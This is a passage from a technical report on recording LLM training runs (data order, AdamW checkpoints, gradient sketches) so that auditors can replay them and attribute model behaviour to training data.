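The software joins the chosen documents into one long stream, with a separator token after each, and cuts the stream into windows of 4,097 tokens. Only then does it divide the work among the GPUs. With R GPUs, window m goes to the GPU whose number is the remainder of m divided by R. Window 130 goes to GPU 34 in a cluster of 48 and to GPU 10 in a cluster of 24, but it contains the same text and belongs to the same step in both. Conventional data loaders often give each GPU its own generator and its own share of the files, so changing the number of GPUs changes the batches. (The project also fixed the order in which the GPUs add their gradients, without which the sums could still differ.)

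Engineering problems split the run into seven segments. Each restart went back to an earlier checkpoint and repeated some steps. Donaghy and colleagues used hashes of those repeated steps to validate each restart, so in practice their method had to recover the exact position in the stream.

Joining documents into a stream complicates the removal of examples. If an auditor deletes a document and recomputes the stream, all the later text moves forward and the boundaries of every later window change, so the auditor would be testing a repacked run. Keeping the document in place and giving its tokens zero weight preserves the windows, but in OPEN-1B context carries across document boundaries, so the removed text still serves as context for later text in the window. Replacing the document with dummy text of the same length removes its content, but the dummy text then becomes context for the documents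 that follow. Anyone making a claim about a model trained this way has to specify which treatment they used, and the records need to include each document's position within its windows.

### When the data arrive during training

Both projects used datasets that were complete before training began. A developer who trains on this morning's conversations can't write the whole plan in advance, and a seed can't generate the order in which users will send messages. The two designs handle this differently.

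| | Logging the order | Computing it from a seed |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for replay, besides the text | Log and manifest | Seed, ordering code, complete list of documents and their lengths |
| Storage | Grows with every microbatch | Grows with the list of documents |
| If one document's entry is lost | A gap in one microbatch | Possibly a different order for many other documents |
| What it establishes | What training used, if the software writes the log while training | What training should have used |
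| Live data | Works as data arrive | Works once the developer closes the list |

If examples go into training within seconds of arriving, a log is the only workable choice. The software should write each microbatch's record before it applies the update, because a crash could otherwise leave weights that depend on unrecorded data. It also needs to record whether the update took place, since a crash between those two steps would leave a record of an update that never happened.

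But many continual training loops work in rounds, and a developer can combine the designs within each round. The invented developer could close the list of eligible conversations at 4 a.m. each day, store a fingerprint of the list, and compute that day's order from a new seed. A conversation that arrives at 4:01 would go into the next day's list. The software would still log the order during training, and at the end of the day it would compare the logged order with the computed one. If they differed because a worker crashed or a batch was repeated, the engineers would find out the same day, while they could still trace the cause. The same procedure would work for Cursor's cycle of about two hours, with more frequent lists.

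Deleting even one conversation can change the computed order, because shuffling 511,999 items generally gives a different result from shuffling 512,000, even with the same seed. The developer therefore has to keep a placeholder in the list for each deleted conversation. If the software joins documents into windows, the placeholder must also record the document's length.

### What developers often leave out

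A data loader usually prepares examples before training needs them, so its position in the dataset can be ahead of the last completed step. Restarting from the loader's position would skip examples that were prepared but not yet used. Donaghy and colleagues save the number of documents taken from each source, the number of completed passes, the state of the generator that picks sources, and the tokens in the partly filled window. Without those tokens, every window after the restart would begin in the wrong place.

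In *CropCop*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) trained an image model for plant diseases on a service with time-limited sessions, so training was often interrupted. Their software saves its state only between optimizer steps, and this state includes the position within the current pass and the state of the random number generators. The software also varies the training images at random, for example by cropping them or changing their brightness. It derives each variation from the seed, the pass number and the image's identifier, so the variation an image gets in a given pass doesn't depend on what came before it. A language model developer can do the same for randomly chosen prompt templates or cut-off points.

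A tokenizer splits text into tokens before training, and a new version may split the same sentence differently. Abdullah X fixed the exact tokenizer version and stored the tokens, with markers showing which ones counted towards the loss. For the Llama run, the preparation software stopped with an error if an example exceeded 512 tokens. Many pipelines cut off the excess instead, so the stored conversation is longer than the text the model saw.

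Training software sometimes skips an update. For OPEN-1B, it skipped five optimizer steps whenever the gradient's overall size exceeded 5, which happened twice in 80,957 steps, at steps 1,782 and 43,737. Ahmed and Abbas also recorded ten skipped updates, which were a side effect of training with low-precision numbers. For an attribution check, the developer needs to record the rule as well as the skipped steps. Removing a few examples could reduce a gradient's size from 5.1 to 4.9, and the counterfactual run would then make an update that the real run skipped. Limits that shrink large gradients raise the same problem, because removing one example can change how much the software shrinks the gradient from the remaining examples. The attribution claim should specify whether the counterfactual run reapplies these rules or copies the real run's decisions.

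Donaghy and colleagues list three filters that they used to exclude data from training. They kept documents from an educational web collection only if these had a quality score of at least 3, which removed about three quarters of the collection. They kept code files only if these had permissive licences and were no larger than 1 MB, and they dropped empty documents. Because the original collections are public, anyone can apply the rules again and see what was left out, but nobody can do this for private conversations that the developer has thrown away.

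Rejected data can explain a behaviour, as they did for Composer's invalid tool calls. For each rejected item, a developer can log an identifier, the time, the filter's version and the reason. If privacy rules forbid even that, the developer can keep daily counts for each reason, which take almost no space. A rising count of interactions discarded for invalid calls could have pointed to Composer's problem.

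Some samplers more often select examples on which the model currently has high loss. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis point out that such a sampler has memory, because its selections depend on earlier versions of the model. A seed alone can't reproduce those selections, so the developer has to log them or save the sampler's scores.

Even careful projects can leave gaps in their records. Ahmed and Abbas kept fingerprints of their dataset, settings and final model, but the surviving notebook for their larger model does not specify the decay rates of AdamW's running averages or the small constant that prevents division by zero. For their smaller model, they lack a complete record of the optimizer and learning rate schedule. They also have the final division of images into training and test sets, but not the full procedure that produced it. They report these gaps and do not claim that anyone could repeat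 the smaller model's training exactly.

### A published minimum

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis propose a checklist of the minimum information others need to replay a training run and attribute its results. The checklist covers many kinds of model, and the table below lists the parts that apply to language models.

| Category | What to record |
|---|---|
| Data | Name, version and split; filtering |
| Architecture | Model family and size; tokenizer |
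| Randomness | Seeds for the initial weights, data order and augmentation; the name of each random stream; number of runs |
| Sampling | Whether examples can repeat within a pass; shuffling rule and seed; grouping by length; packing |
| Optimizer and related state | Type of optimizer; any averaging of weights; what carries over or resets at each boundary |
| Schedules | Learning rate settings, warm-up and restarts, and whether a restart clears the optimizer state |
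| Preprocessing | Tokenization and truncation; any changes during training |
| Computation | Number of steps, batch size, gradient accumulation, timing of evaluations, hardware |
| Test inputs | Number, construction and reuse |
| Measures | Task scores, distances between models' outputs, definitions of effect sizes |
| Uncertainty | Method for confidence intervals; the margin for claiming no material difference; treatment of multiple tests |
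| Files | Configurations, order hashes, logs of optimizer state, code version, evaluation scripts |

The checklist is useful for describing a run as a whole, and it covers the measurement of behaviour, which Abdullah X's log does not. For continual training, the developer has to replace the dataset's name and version with the fingerprint of each day's list, because a name and version identify little when the dataset changes every day. The developer also has to add entries for arrival times, skipped updates and individual rejected items.

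An order hash lets two people confirm that they have the same sequence, but nobody can recover a lost sequence from it. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis therefore recommend in their survey that developers also store the exact sequence of identifiers.

### How a missing field shows up on replay

Suppose the developer recorded hashes after every step, and an auditor replays day 200 of the invented training run without removing any data. The replay matches up to step 199,417 and fails at step 199,418. If the developer hashed the weights and the optimizer state separately, as Abdullah X did, the auditor can narrow down the cause by checking which hashes differ.

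AdamW's running averages at a given step depend on the gradients and not on the current learning rate. If the optimizer state matches after the first bad step but the weights do not, the gradient was right, and the likely culprit is the learning rate or the weight decay. If neither matches, the replay probably used different data, a different order or different random draws. (Different hardware or software can produce the same pattern, so the auditor should rule that out first.)

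| Missing or wrong item | What the replay shows |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | Optimizer state matches after the first bad step; weights do not |
| Identity of the examples | Neither matches |
| Order within a microbatch | Neither matches, perhaps only because of rounding; the difference is larger if random draws depend on position |
| Seed | Neither matches if training uses random draws; no effect otherwise |
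| Mark for the end of an update | The update comes too early or too late, in conflict with the step numbers in the log |
| Tokenizer version | Everything matches until the first example that the two versions divide differently |
| Loader position or leftover tokens | The mismatch begins at the first step after a restart |
| Skipped update | The recorded hashes stay the same across the step, but the replayed ones change |
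| Rejected data | Everything matches |

A successful replay therefore shows that the developer kept enough to repeat the training, but it gives no assurance about the filters. The replay would reproduce the model bit for bit even if the developer had lost every record of the rejected conversations. To find such gaps, the auditor has to compare the number of conversations that arrived each day with the numbers the developer used, held back and rejected.

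## Saving checkpoints and optimizer state

The data order and seeds let an auditor repeat training steps, but only from a state that the developer saved. For a model trained with AdamW, that state consists of the weights, the two running averages AdamW keeps for each weight, and the step count.

### The AdamW update

Write θ for the weights, g for the summed gradient at a step, m for the running average of gradients and v for the running average of their squares. In the version that Deng and colleagues set out, step t first updates the averages:

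m_t = β₁ m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) g_t

v_t = β₂ v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) g_t²

It then changes the weights:

θ_{t+1} = (1 − ηλ) θ_t − η m̂_t / (√v̂_t + ε)

AdamW applies every operation to each weight separately. η is the learning rate, λ sets the weight decay, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The constants β₁ and β₂, often 0.9 and 0.999, determine how slowly the averages change. Both averages start at zero and are too small early in training, so AdamW divides them by 1 − β₁^{t+1} and 1 − β₂^{t+1} to get m̂ and v̂. These divisors depend on the step count, so a checkpoint needs to include it.

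Two models with the same weights can therefore learn different things from the same batch. For example, suppose three hypothetical copies of a model are late in training, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and no weight decay. The next batch gives one particular weight a gradient of 0.01 in every copy.

| Copy | m before the step | v before the step | Change in the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −0.00002 |
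| B | −0.01 | 0.0001 | +0.000016 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.000002 |

Copy B moves in the opposite direction from A because its earlier gradients outweigh the new one. Copy C moves a tenth as far as A because its recent gradients were about ten times larger. Removing an example that supplied 0.001 of the gradient would change the step by about 0.0000002 in A and B, and by a tenth of that in C.

An auditor who has only the weights could start both averages at zero, but this distorts the first steps. If the step count also restarts, m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g², so the first update moves almost every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient. If the auditor keeps the real step count, the first update is about three times the learning rate. The old m's contribution falls below 1% after 44 steps, but the old v's takes about 4,600 steps, which is more than four days of the invented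 training run. By then the replayed weights differ from those of the original run.

### How large a full checkpoint is

For each weight, a full checkpoint stores the weight itself and its two averages in float32, the standard 32-bit format. Each number takes 4 bytes, so the checkpoint needs 12 bytes per weight, or 96 GB for the invented model. The weights alone take 32 GB, or 16 GB in a 16-bit format, which developers often use for releases. The developer should save between updates, because a checkpoint made halfway through the 64 microbatches would also need the partly summed gradient, which adds 32 GB.

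Abdullah X measured starting checkpoints of 649 MB for Pythia 160M and 11.1 GB for Pythia 2.8B. Both sizes equal 4 bytes per weight, which is enough for float32 weights alone, probably because the software had not created AdamW's averages before the first step. Later checkpoints with both averages in float32 would be about three times as large.

### What attribution loses without the optimizer state

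Deng and colleagues divide the error of attribution scores that follow a training run into three kinds. Configuration error occurs when the formula does not match the real training, for example by assuming the wrong optimizer, batches or learning rates. Algorithm error comes from mathematical shortcuts, mainly the assumption that small changes have proportional effects. System error comes from rounding and from GPUs that do not repeat their arithmetic exactly, and it also affects retraining. Once the batches and learning rates were matched to the training log, the largest remaining mismatch was the optimizer, because earlier formulas assumed plain gradient steps.

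The correction tracks how removing an example changes the weights and AdamW's two running averages, m for the gradient and v for its square. If the example contributed g_z to the gradient g, removing it changes m by −(1 − β₁) g_z and, to a first approximation, v by −2(1 − β₂) g g_z. These changes alter the weights, which changes the gradient at the next step and therefore both averages again. The calculation needs m and v at every step because they determine how strongly each change affects the weights.

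The table lists more rank correlations between these predictions and the results of retraining with a single occurrence left out. All the models were trained with AdamW. The step counts follow from the dataset and batch sizes.

| Model and training data | Steps | Learning rate | Following AdamW | Assuming plain gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 512 passages of 128 tokens | 48 | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
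| GPT-2, 512 passages of 128 tokens | 48 | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| GPT-2, 512 passages of 256 tokens | 48 | 0.0001 | 0.672 | 0.321 |
| GPT-2, 512 passages of 256 tokens | 48 | 0.00001 | 0.810 | 0.420 |
| GPT-2, 1,024 passages of 256 tokens | 96 | 0.0001 | 0.327 | 0.158 |
| GPT-2, 1,024 passages of 256 tokens | 96 | 0.00001 | 0.785 | 0.393 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 512 instructions | 64 | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
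| Llama 3.2 1B, 512 instructions | 64 | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |
| Small image classifier | 78 | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| Small image classifier | 78 | 0.000001 | 0.948 | 0.833 |

For the language models, the AdamW formula roughly doubled the correlation, but this advantage depends on matching the optimizer the developer used. When the team trained the image classifier with plain gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.001, the correlation was 0.707 with the plain formula and 0.047 with the AdamW formula.

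The remaining error came mostly from the assumption of proportional effects, and it grew with the learning rate and the number of steps left in the run. Doubling the number of 256-token passages, and so the length of the GPT-2 run, lowered the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327 at the higher learning rate but by only 0.025 at the lower one. In the image classifiers, when a batch came near the end of training, the predictions ranked its examples almost perfectly at all three learning rates in that test.

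Deng and colleagues also derived an approximate size for the error that step t adds to weight i:

η (‖d‖² / √v̂ᵢ + [Hd]ᵢ² / v̂ᵢ)

Here d is the estimated change in the weights so far caused by the removal, and H is the Hessian of the batch loss. Because d is squared, a removal that moves the weights twice as far has twice the predicted effect but about four times the error. Adding up the scores for single occurrences may therefore poorly predict the effect of removing a group of 4,000. The developer can calculate this error estimate from the recorded run without retraining, but needs the optimizer state because the formula contains v̂. In the image classifiers, the estimate's rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89.

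These experiments give good reason to save the optimizer state. They are weaker evidence about long stretches of training, since the language model runs in the table lasted at most 96 steps and the invented claim covers 31,000 steps. The team also tracked only random subsets of the language models' weights to limit the computation, so part of the error in the language model rows may come from the weights they left out.

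### How far apart to space checkpoints

A replay has to start from a checkpoint saved before a disputed example first appears. If checkpoints are C steps apart and that first appearance is equally likely to fall anywhere between two of them, the replay repeats about C/2 extra steps on average. The runs with and without the disputed examples are identical over those steps, so the auditor can compute the steps once, save the state, and start both runs from there.

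Wider spacing saves storage and costs computation. Suppose that keeping one checkpoint costs as much as running s training steps, that training lasts N steps, and that the developer expects q investigations while it keeps the checkpoints. The total cost that depends on the spacing, measured in steps, is

sN/C + qC/2,

which is lowest when C = √(2sN/q). With invented values of s = 50, N = 365,000 and q = 10, the best spacing is about 1,900 steps, or one checkpoint every two days. Four times as many investigations would only halve it. The formula ignores the cost of delay, so a developer who may need an answer within hours should save more often.

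Where a checkpoint falls can matter more than the average spacing between checkpoints. In the invented training run, a checkpoint at the start of each day's round lets an auditor remove any of that day's conversations without repeating the previous day's training. The developer should also save a checkpoint just before changing a filter or a reward, because one saved just afterwards already includes the effect of the change. The records should state whether a checkpoint's label refers to the state before or after the numbered step. Abdullah X uses checkpoint k for the state immediately before step k, so it is a safe starting point if the first removed example belongs to step k. If the label meant the state after step k, that example would already have affected the weights.

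Closely spaced checkpoints also let several machines replay different days of the real run at the same time. The counterfactual run has to be computed one day after another, because day 201 starts from the altered weights at the end of day 200.

### When the disputed examples are scattered

No checkpoint schedule helps much if the disputed examples are spread through the whole run. Abdullah X works out the expected cost for a run with T positions, each used once, of which m are affected and fall at random. The affected positions divide the run into m + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the first one comes on average at position

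(T + 1)/(m + 1).

If the developer happens to have a checkpoint immediately before it, the auditor has to replay everything from there to the end. The expected share of the run is

(T + 1)m / (T(m + 1)) ≈ m/(m + 1).

| Affected positions | Expected share of the run to replay |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 12 | 92.3% |
| 20 | 95.2% |
| 203 | 99.5% |
| 1,013 | 99.9% |

In the invented training run, removing a user whose 12 conversations fell at random across the year would mean replaying about 337,000 of the 365,000 steps. The Pythia 2.8B experiment had the same problem. Its 1,013 deleted examples were scattered among 20,256, and the earliest appeared in step 2, so the replay had to start from the checkpoint at step 0. It took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training.

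The formula overestimates how much training must be replayed when the examples arrived together. The replay for the invented claim covers less than a tenth of the year, because all the disputed occurrences fall on day 200. An auditor can also limit a claim about scattered data to one stretch of training. The starting state then still includes the effect of any earlier occurrences, so the result covers only the effect of the occurrences within that stretch.

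### Storing few states and recomputing the rest

MAGIC needs the state at every step in reverse order. Engstrom and colleagues supply these states with an algorithm called REPLAY, which divides the run into k segments, saves the state at the start of each, and recreates the states inside a segment only when it reaches that segment.

In a run of nine steps with k = 3, where the states before each step are numbered 0 to 8, the algorithm runs the training once and saves states 0, 3 and 6. It then trains forward from state 6 to recreate states 7 and 8, works backwards through the last three steps, and deletes what it no longer needs. It does the same from state 3 and then from state 0. In a longer run, the algorithm keeps dividing each segment into k smaller ones until a segment contains only k steps.

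A run of T steps needs log_k(T) levels of division. At each level, the algorithm stores up to k states and repeats the equivalent of one full training run, so in total it stores about k log_k(T) states and runs an extra T log_k(T) training steps. For the 31,000-step stretch of the invented claim, the choices are roughly as follows.

| k | States held at once | Storage at 96 GB each | Extra passes over the stretch |
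|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2.9 TB | 15 |
| 32 | 96 | 9.2 TB | 3 |
| 177 | 354 | 34 TB | 2 |
| No division: every state saved | 31,000 | 2,976 TB | 0 |

This storage is temporary, and the permanent archive needs only one checkpoint for the whole stretch. If the developer also kept daily checkpoints, the auditor could work backwards one day at a time. With k = 32, each day of 1,000 steps would need two extra passes and about 64 temporary states, or 6.1 TB. Engstrom and colleagues also considered reversing each update mathematically. This would need no saved states, but many optimizers are not reversible, and rounding errors cause problems in practice.

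Exact states can make the resulting scores very accurate. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, and removed random sets of 1% of its training data. MAGIC's predictions correlated at 0.97 with the results of retraining, while two earlier methods did no better than chance. Accuracy declined as they increased the share of data removed to as much as 20%.

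Without replay, the same checkpoint can be nearly useless for this purpose. In *MathaMAGICal*'s tests on small language models learning arithmetic, MAGIC replayed short stretches of training from saved checkpoints, and its scores had correlations of 0.57 to 0.99 with retraining results. A simpler method that compared gradients at a single checkpoint had correlations near zero on the same tests.

An average over 500 prompts counts as one measured behaviour and takes one backward calculation, because the auditor can average the prompts' gradients first. Finding the data behind each prompt separately would take 500. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* describes a way to use fewer. Each backward calculation measures a chosen mixture of prompts, and an additional forward calculation shows how much of the result belongs to each prompt. The method then estimates the scores for all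 the prompts from a small number of mixtures. These estimates are no longer exact, but the method performed better than the alternatives on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million weights.

### When replay is only approximate

If the GPUs add numbers in a different order, the replay drifts from the original run, and recreated states can no longer replace saved ones. Daily checkpoints limit this drift when an auditor replays the real run, because each day's replay can start from a saved state. The counterfactual run has no such checkpoints, so it can drift for the whole 31 days. REPLAY also recreates some states more than once, and if the copies differ, the backward calculation combines steps from slightly different runs.

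An auditor can measure how much the drift matters by replaying the real stretch of training several times without removing anything. If the agreement score of the day 230 checkpoint varies by 0.05 between these replays, the auditor could tell a difference of 0.2 after the removal apart from drift, but not a difference of 0.03.

Scores for individual examples seem to depend heavily on the particular run. *MathaMAGICal* reports rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.09 for scores of the same blocks of text in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, so a block's score in one run was almost useless for predicting its score in another. Patterns across whole types of data, such as worked examples, were similar across runs. These correlations are a worst case, because a replay that drifts through rounding stays much closer to the original than a run with a different seed does. Deng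 and colleagues found that rounding and GPU differences contributed little to the total error, but they measured this on an image classifier trained for 78 steps.

An approximate replay may therefore be accurate enough for a claim about a large group of similar conversations but not for singling out one of them. Robotics researchers already use group-level scores. In *GUILD*, Dass, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use MAGIC to decide which demonstrations to collect for training a robot. They average the scores of all the demonstrations for a task and recalculate them after each new batch, because the scores apply only to the current dataset.

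### Compressing checkpoints

Lossless compression restores the same bits, so it doesn't affect replay, but it saves only a modest amount of space. A float32 number has 1 bit for its sign, 8 for its exponent, which gives its rough size, and 23 for its remaining digits. Exponents repeat often among trained weights, but the other digits look almost random. If only the exponents compress, the saving is at most 8 of every 32 bits. The hypothetical 96 GB checkpoint would shrink to 72 GB at best.

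Storing the difference from the previous checkpoint can save more space on the weights. Near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, neighbouring float32 values are about 0.000000002 apart, so an update of 0.00002 usually changes only the last 14 or so of the 32 bits. Fewer bits stay the same after 1,000 steps, and m is unrelated to its value a day earlier, so differences work best between checkpoints close together. The developer should still store a complete checkpoint at intervals, because one damaged difference makes all the later ones in the chain unusable.

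If replay is exact, deleting checkpoints saves more storage than compressing them. The developer can replay from Monday's checkpoint to Tuesday's, confirm that the state hashes match, and delete Tuesday's. Deleting every second day's checkpoint this way halves the storage, and anyone who needs a missing state can recreate it in 1,000 steps. This works only as long as the developer can still run the same software on the same type of hardware.

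Lossy compression discards some of the bits. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format, keeps the full exponent of a 32-bit number but only 7 of its 23 fraction bits, so rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%. Storing both averages in bfloat16 reduces the hypothetical checkpoint to 64 GB, and storing the weights that way too reduces it to 48 GB. Rounding the weights is riskier because neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, six times the size of an update of 0.00002, so rounding can erase the effect of several steps.

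A coarser format that uses one scale for many numbers may round the smallest values of v to zero. AdamW divides by the square root of v, so the next update to a weight whose gradients had been steady would then be about 30 times too large.

A replay from a rounded checkpoint will not match the original hashes, and the differences can grow over the following steps. The auditor can still start both runs from the same rounded state and compare them, but the result applies to a run close to the original and has the same limits as any approximate replay.

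The developer can avoid this by loading the rounded checkpoint back into the live training run, so that the original run also continues from the rounded state. Replay from that checkpoint can then be exact. Doing this disturbs the model slightly at every save, so the developer should first test the effect on a short run. The log also has to record the step and the rounding method, because any replay that passes through a save has to round the same way.

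## Saving compressed gradients during training

An auditor who has a checkpoint and the original text can recompute a training example's gradient, but only by running the model on the example again. Training already computed that gradient once and discarded it. Storing the full gradient is impractical, because one example's gradient for a model with 8 billion weights takes 16 GB in a 16-bit format (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*). A gradient sketch reduces it to between a few kilobytes and a few megabytes.

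### From a gradient to a sketch

Let g be one example's gradient, a list of p numbers. The training software multiplies it by a fixed random matrix Φ with k rows and p columns, where k is far smaller than p, and stores the k numbers of Φg. Each entry of Φ is +1/√k or −1/√k, chosen at random from a seed, and the software uses the same Φ for every example. Later, an auditor computes the gradient h of the loss on a test text, multiplies it by the same Φ, and takes the inner product of the two short vectors:

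(Φg) · (Φh) ≈ g · h.

A positive result suggests that training on the example lowered the loss on the test text. Sindlinger and colleagues used this approach in their Wikipedia experiment because they could store one sketch per example and reuse it for every later query.

In a small example with p = 4 and k = 2, the vectors g = (2, 1, 0, −1) and h = (1, 1, 1, 0) have inner product 3.

| Signs in the row | Row times g | Row times h | Product |
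|---|---|---|---|
| + + − − | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| + − + + | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying by 1/√2 gives the sketches (2.83, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), whose inner product is 2. The estimate is off by 1, which is unsurprising with only two rows.

This works because each row's product equals g · h on average. When the product is multiplied out, the terms that pair an entry of g with the corresponding entry of h have their sign multiplied by itself, which always gives +1, so they add up to g · h. The terms that pair different entries have random signs and cancel on average. Over all 16 possible rows of four signs, the average product is exactly 3, the value of g · h.

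More rows bring the estimate closer to this average. The typical error is roughly ‖g‖‖h‖/√k, where ‖g‖ is the length of g, and does not depend on p. With 1,024 rows, the error is about 3% of ‖g‖‖h‖, and halving it takes four times as many rows. If the true inner product is only 1% of ‖g‖‖h‖, even its sign can't be reliably determined from a sketch of 1,024 numbers.

Groups of conversations are easier to assess than single ones. The sum of 4,000 sketches is the sketch of the summed gradients, so an auditor can score the whole group with one inner product. If the conversations all push the model slightly in the same direction, the shared part of their gradients adds up while the unrelated parts partly cancel.

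### Making sketches layer by layer

TRAK, an attribution method from 2023, multiplies the flattened gradient by a random matrix. For the invented model, a matrix with 1,024 rows would have about 8 trillion entries. Software can regenerate the entries from the random seed instead of storing them, but it still has to build the full gradient and multiply it by the matrix.

LoGra and TrackStar, two later methods, take advantage of how gradients arise. In a linear layer, each token t has an input vector a_t and a vector b_t that gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The example's gradient for that layer is the sum over tokens of b_t a_tᵀ, a matrix with one entry per weight. The two methods use one small random matrix for each side:

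P_out (Σ b_t a_tᵀ) P_inᵀ = Σ (P_out b_t)(P_in a_t)ᵀ.

The software can compute the right-hand side without building the full gradient, because it shrinks both vectors before multiplying them. A hypothetical layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights. Shrinking each vector to 32 numbers gives a sketch of 1,024 numbers. The two random matrices that do this have 262,144 entries in total, while a single matrix that compressed the full gradient to the same size would have 17 billion.

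LoGra stores the compressed gradients directly. TrackStar first divides the gradient by a measure of its usual size, taken from Adam's average of squared gradients. Both methods then correct for the curvature of the loss, and TrackStar also scales the corrected gradients to unit length.

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on a small GPT-2 model and about 233,000 Wikipedia training sequences. Their own method, LoRIF, treats each layer's sketch as a small matrix and stores it as the product of thinner ones. In its most compact form, a 32-by-32 sketch takes 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The table also includes EK-FAC, an influence-function method that stores curvature estimates and recomputes every training gradient when a query arrives. The sizes per example are calculated from the reported totals.

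| Method | Stored per example | LDS | Time for 487 test texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner products without curvature | 2,650 kB | 0.058 | 210 s |
| TrackStar | 2,650 kB | 0.262 | 241 s |
| LoGra | 2,650 kB | 0.312 | 211 s |
| LoGra | 660 kB | 0.214 | 56 s |
| LoGra | 165 kB | 0.137 | 16 s |
| LoRIF | 2,350 kB | 0.343 | 287 s |
| LoRIF | 76 kB | 0.207 | 26 s |
| EK-FAC | None | 0.394 | 20 hours |

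Longer sketches predicted retraining better, but the curvature correction mattered more than length. Plain inner products scored only 0.058 even with the longest sketches. Compression is not the main reason that all these scores are far below 1. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate test on GPT-2 in which TrackStar, with 1,024 numbers per layer, had an LDS of 0.184. EK-FAC without compression scored 0.257, while MAGIC, which follows the whole training run, scored 0.983.

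Retraining OLMo-3-7B, which has 7 billion weights, would have taken too much compute, so Li and colleagues instead trained it for one extra step on the examples each method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of the target text rose. The rise was 0.55% for LoGra with 1,639 GiB of sketches, 0.50% for LoRIF with 81 GiB, and 0.99% for LoRIF with 647 GiB.

Heo and colleagues compress further by keeping only the sign of each number, plus one average size per layer. On GPT-2, their 96 kB sketches predicted the results of retraining better than any compressed method they tested at 1,536 kB. For a model with 32 billion weights, a sketch took about 116 kB instead of 62 GB, and computing and storing it took 0.25 seconds on one GPU. At that scale they could check only whether the rankings agreed with EK-FAC's, not whether they matched the results of retraining.

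Heo and colleagues choose which directions to keep by analysing the gradients of a finished model, which is a problem for continual training. A model that changes every day would need a new analysis from time to time, and each set of directions takes up about 1 GB per layer in their largest configuration. A developer can instead choose a random projection on day 1 and use it all year.

Each of these experiments computed all its training gradients at one checkpoint, usually the last. Sketches saved during training are computed from the weights the model had when it trained on the data, so the scores above are only indirect evidence of how well such sketches would work.

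### How long a sketch needs to be

The argument about cancelling signs covers inner products, but LoGra and TrackStar use scores of the form

gᵀ (F + λI)⁻¹ h,

where F is a curvature estimate and λ, the damping, is a small number added to keep the inverse stable. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions*, show that preserving distances between gradients does not by itself preserve these scores, because the projection also changes the matrix that the method inverts.

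Without damping, the sketch needs at least as many numbers as F has independent directions, which in a large model is usually about the number of training examples. One day of the invented training would need 512,000 numbers per sketch. With damping λ, the required length depends on the effective dimension of F, which is the sum of μ/(μ + λ) over its eigenvalues μ. Each eigenvalue measures the curvature in one direction. If the eigenvalues were 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and λ were 1, F would have five independent directions but an effective dimension of about 2.5. For an error of size ε, the sketch length must grow in proportion to the effective dimension divided by ε².

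An auditor can therefore make a short sketch more reliable by raising the damping λ, but this changes the score being estimated. A developer who chooses a short sketch during training limits how little damping an auditor can use later. If the developer projects the two sides of a layer separately, each side's sketch must also be long enough on its own. Test texts unlike anything in the training data introduce a further error, which shrinks as the sketch gets longer.

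### Combining test texts instead of training gradients

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* compresses the queries, not the training gradients. The attributions form a table Y with a row for each test text and a column for each training example. Each entry is the effect of that example's weight on that text. MAGIC computes one row with each backward calculation.

Differentiation is linear, so a backward calculation that starts from a weighted mixture z of the test texts' gradients returns the rows of Y mixed with the same weights, zᵀY. A forward calculation then gives the inner product of each unknown row with that mixture. After B rounds, the method estimates each row as the closest combination of the B mixtures.

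The paper proposes two ways to choose the mixtures. MAGE picks those that account for most of the total size of the test gradients. SPELL starts the same way and then rescales the mixtures so that every test text counts about equally.

The experiments used an image classifier with 10 million weights, trained on 50,000 pictures, and a language model with 92 million weights, fine-tuned for 256 steps on 2,048 passages from children's stories. For each model, the researchers retrained 300 times with a random 1% of the training data removed and another 300 times with 5% removed. They repeated this for ten runs of the classifier and four of the language model. The table gives the LDS for 500 test items with 1% of the training data removed.

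| Method | Classifier, 50 rounds | Classifier, 100 rounds | Language model, 50 rounds | Language model, 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 0.335 | 0.454 | 0.393 | 0.545 |
| Random mixtures | 0.246 | 0.357 | 0.319 | 0.454 |
| MAGE | 0.236 | 0.343 | 0.298 | 0.434 |
| One test item per round | 0.223 | 0.341 | 0.268 | 0.412 |

MAGIC used a separate calculation for each of the 500 items and scored 0.909 on the classifier and 0.995 on the language model. SPELL was about half as accurate, using a fifth as many backward calculations.

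MAGE reconstructed the table Y best overall but predicted retraining worse than SPELL because the table's rows differ in size by more than seven orders of magnitude. In the classifier, the largest quarter of rows held 99% of the table's sum of squares, so a method can reproduce nearly all of that sum while getting most test items wrong. With 1,000 test images and 500 rounds, MAGE's overall error was 0.0045, but its average error per image was 0.447. The lengths of the test gradients ranked the rows almost perfectly by size, so an auditor can use them to check for this imbalance before starting.

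The method still needs the full state at every step, as MAGIC does, so an archive of training sketches can't replace exact replay. The method is useful when an auditor wants separate scores for many prompts, but checking the invented claim doesn't require them.

### Capturing sketches and recording how they were made

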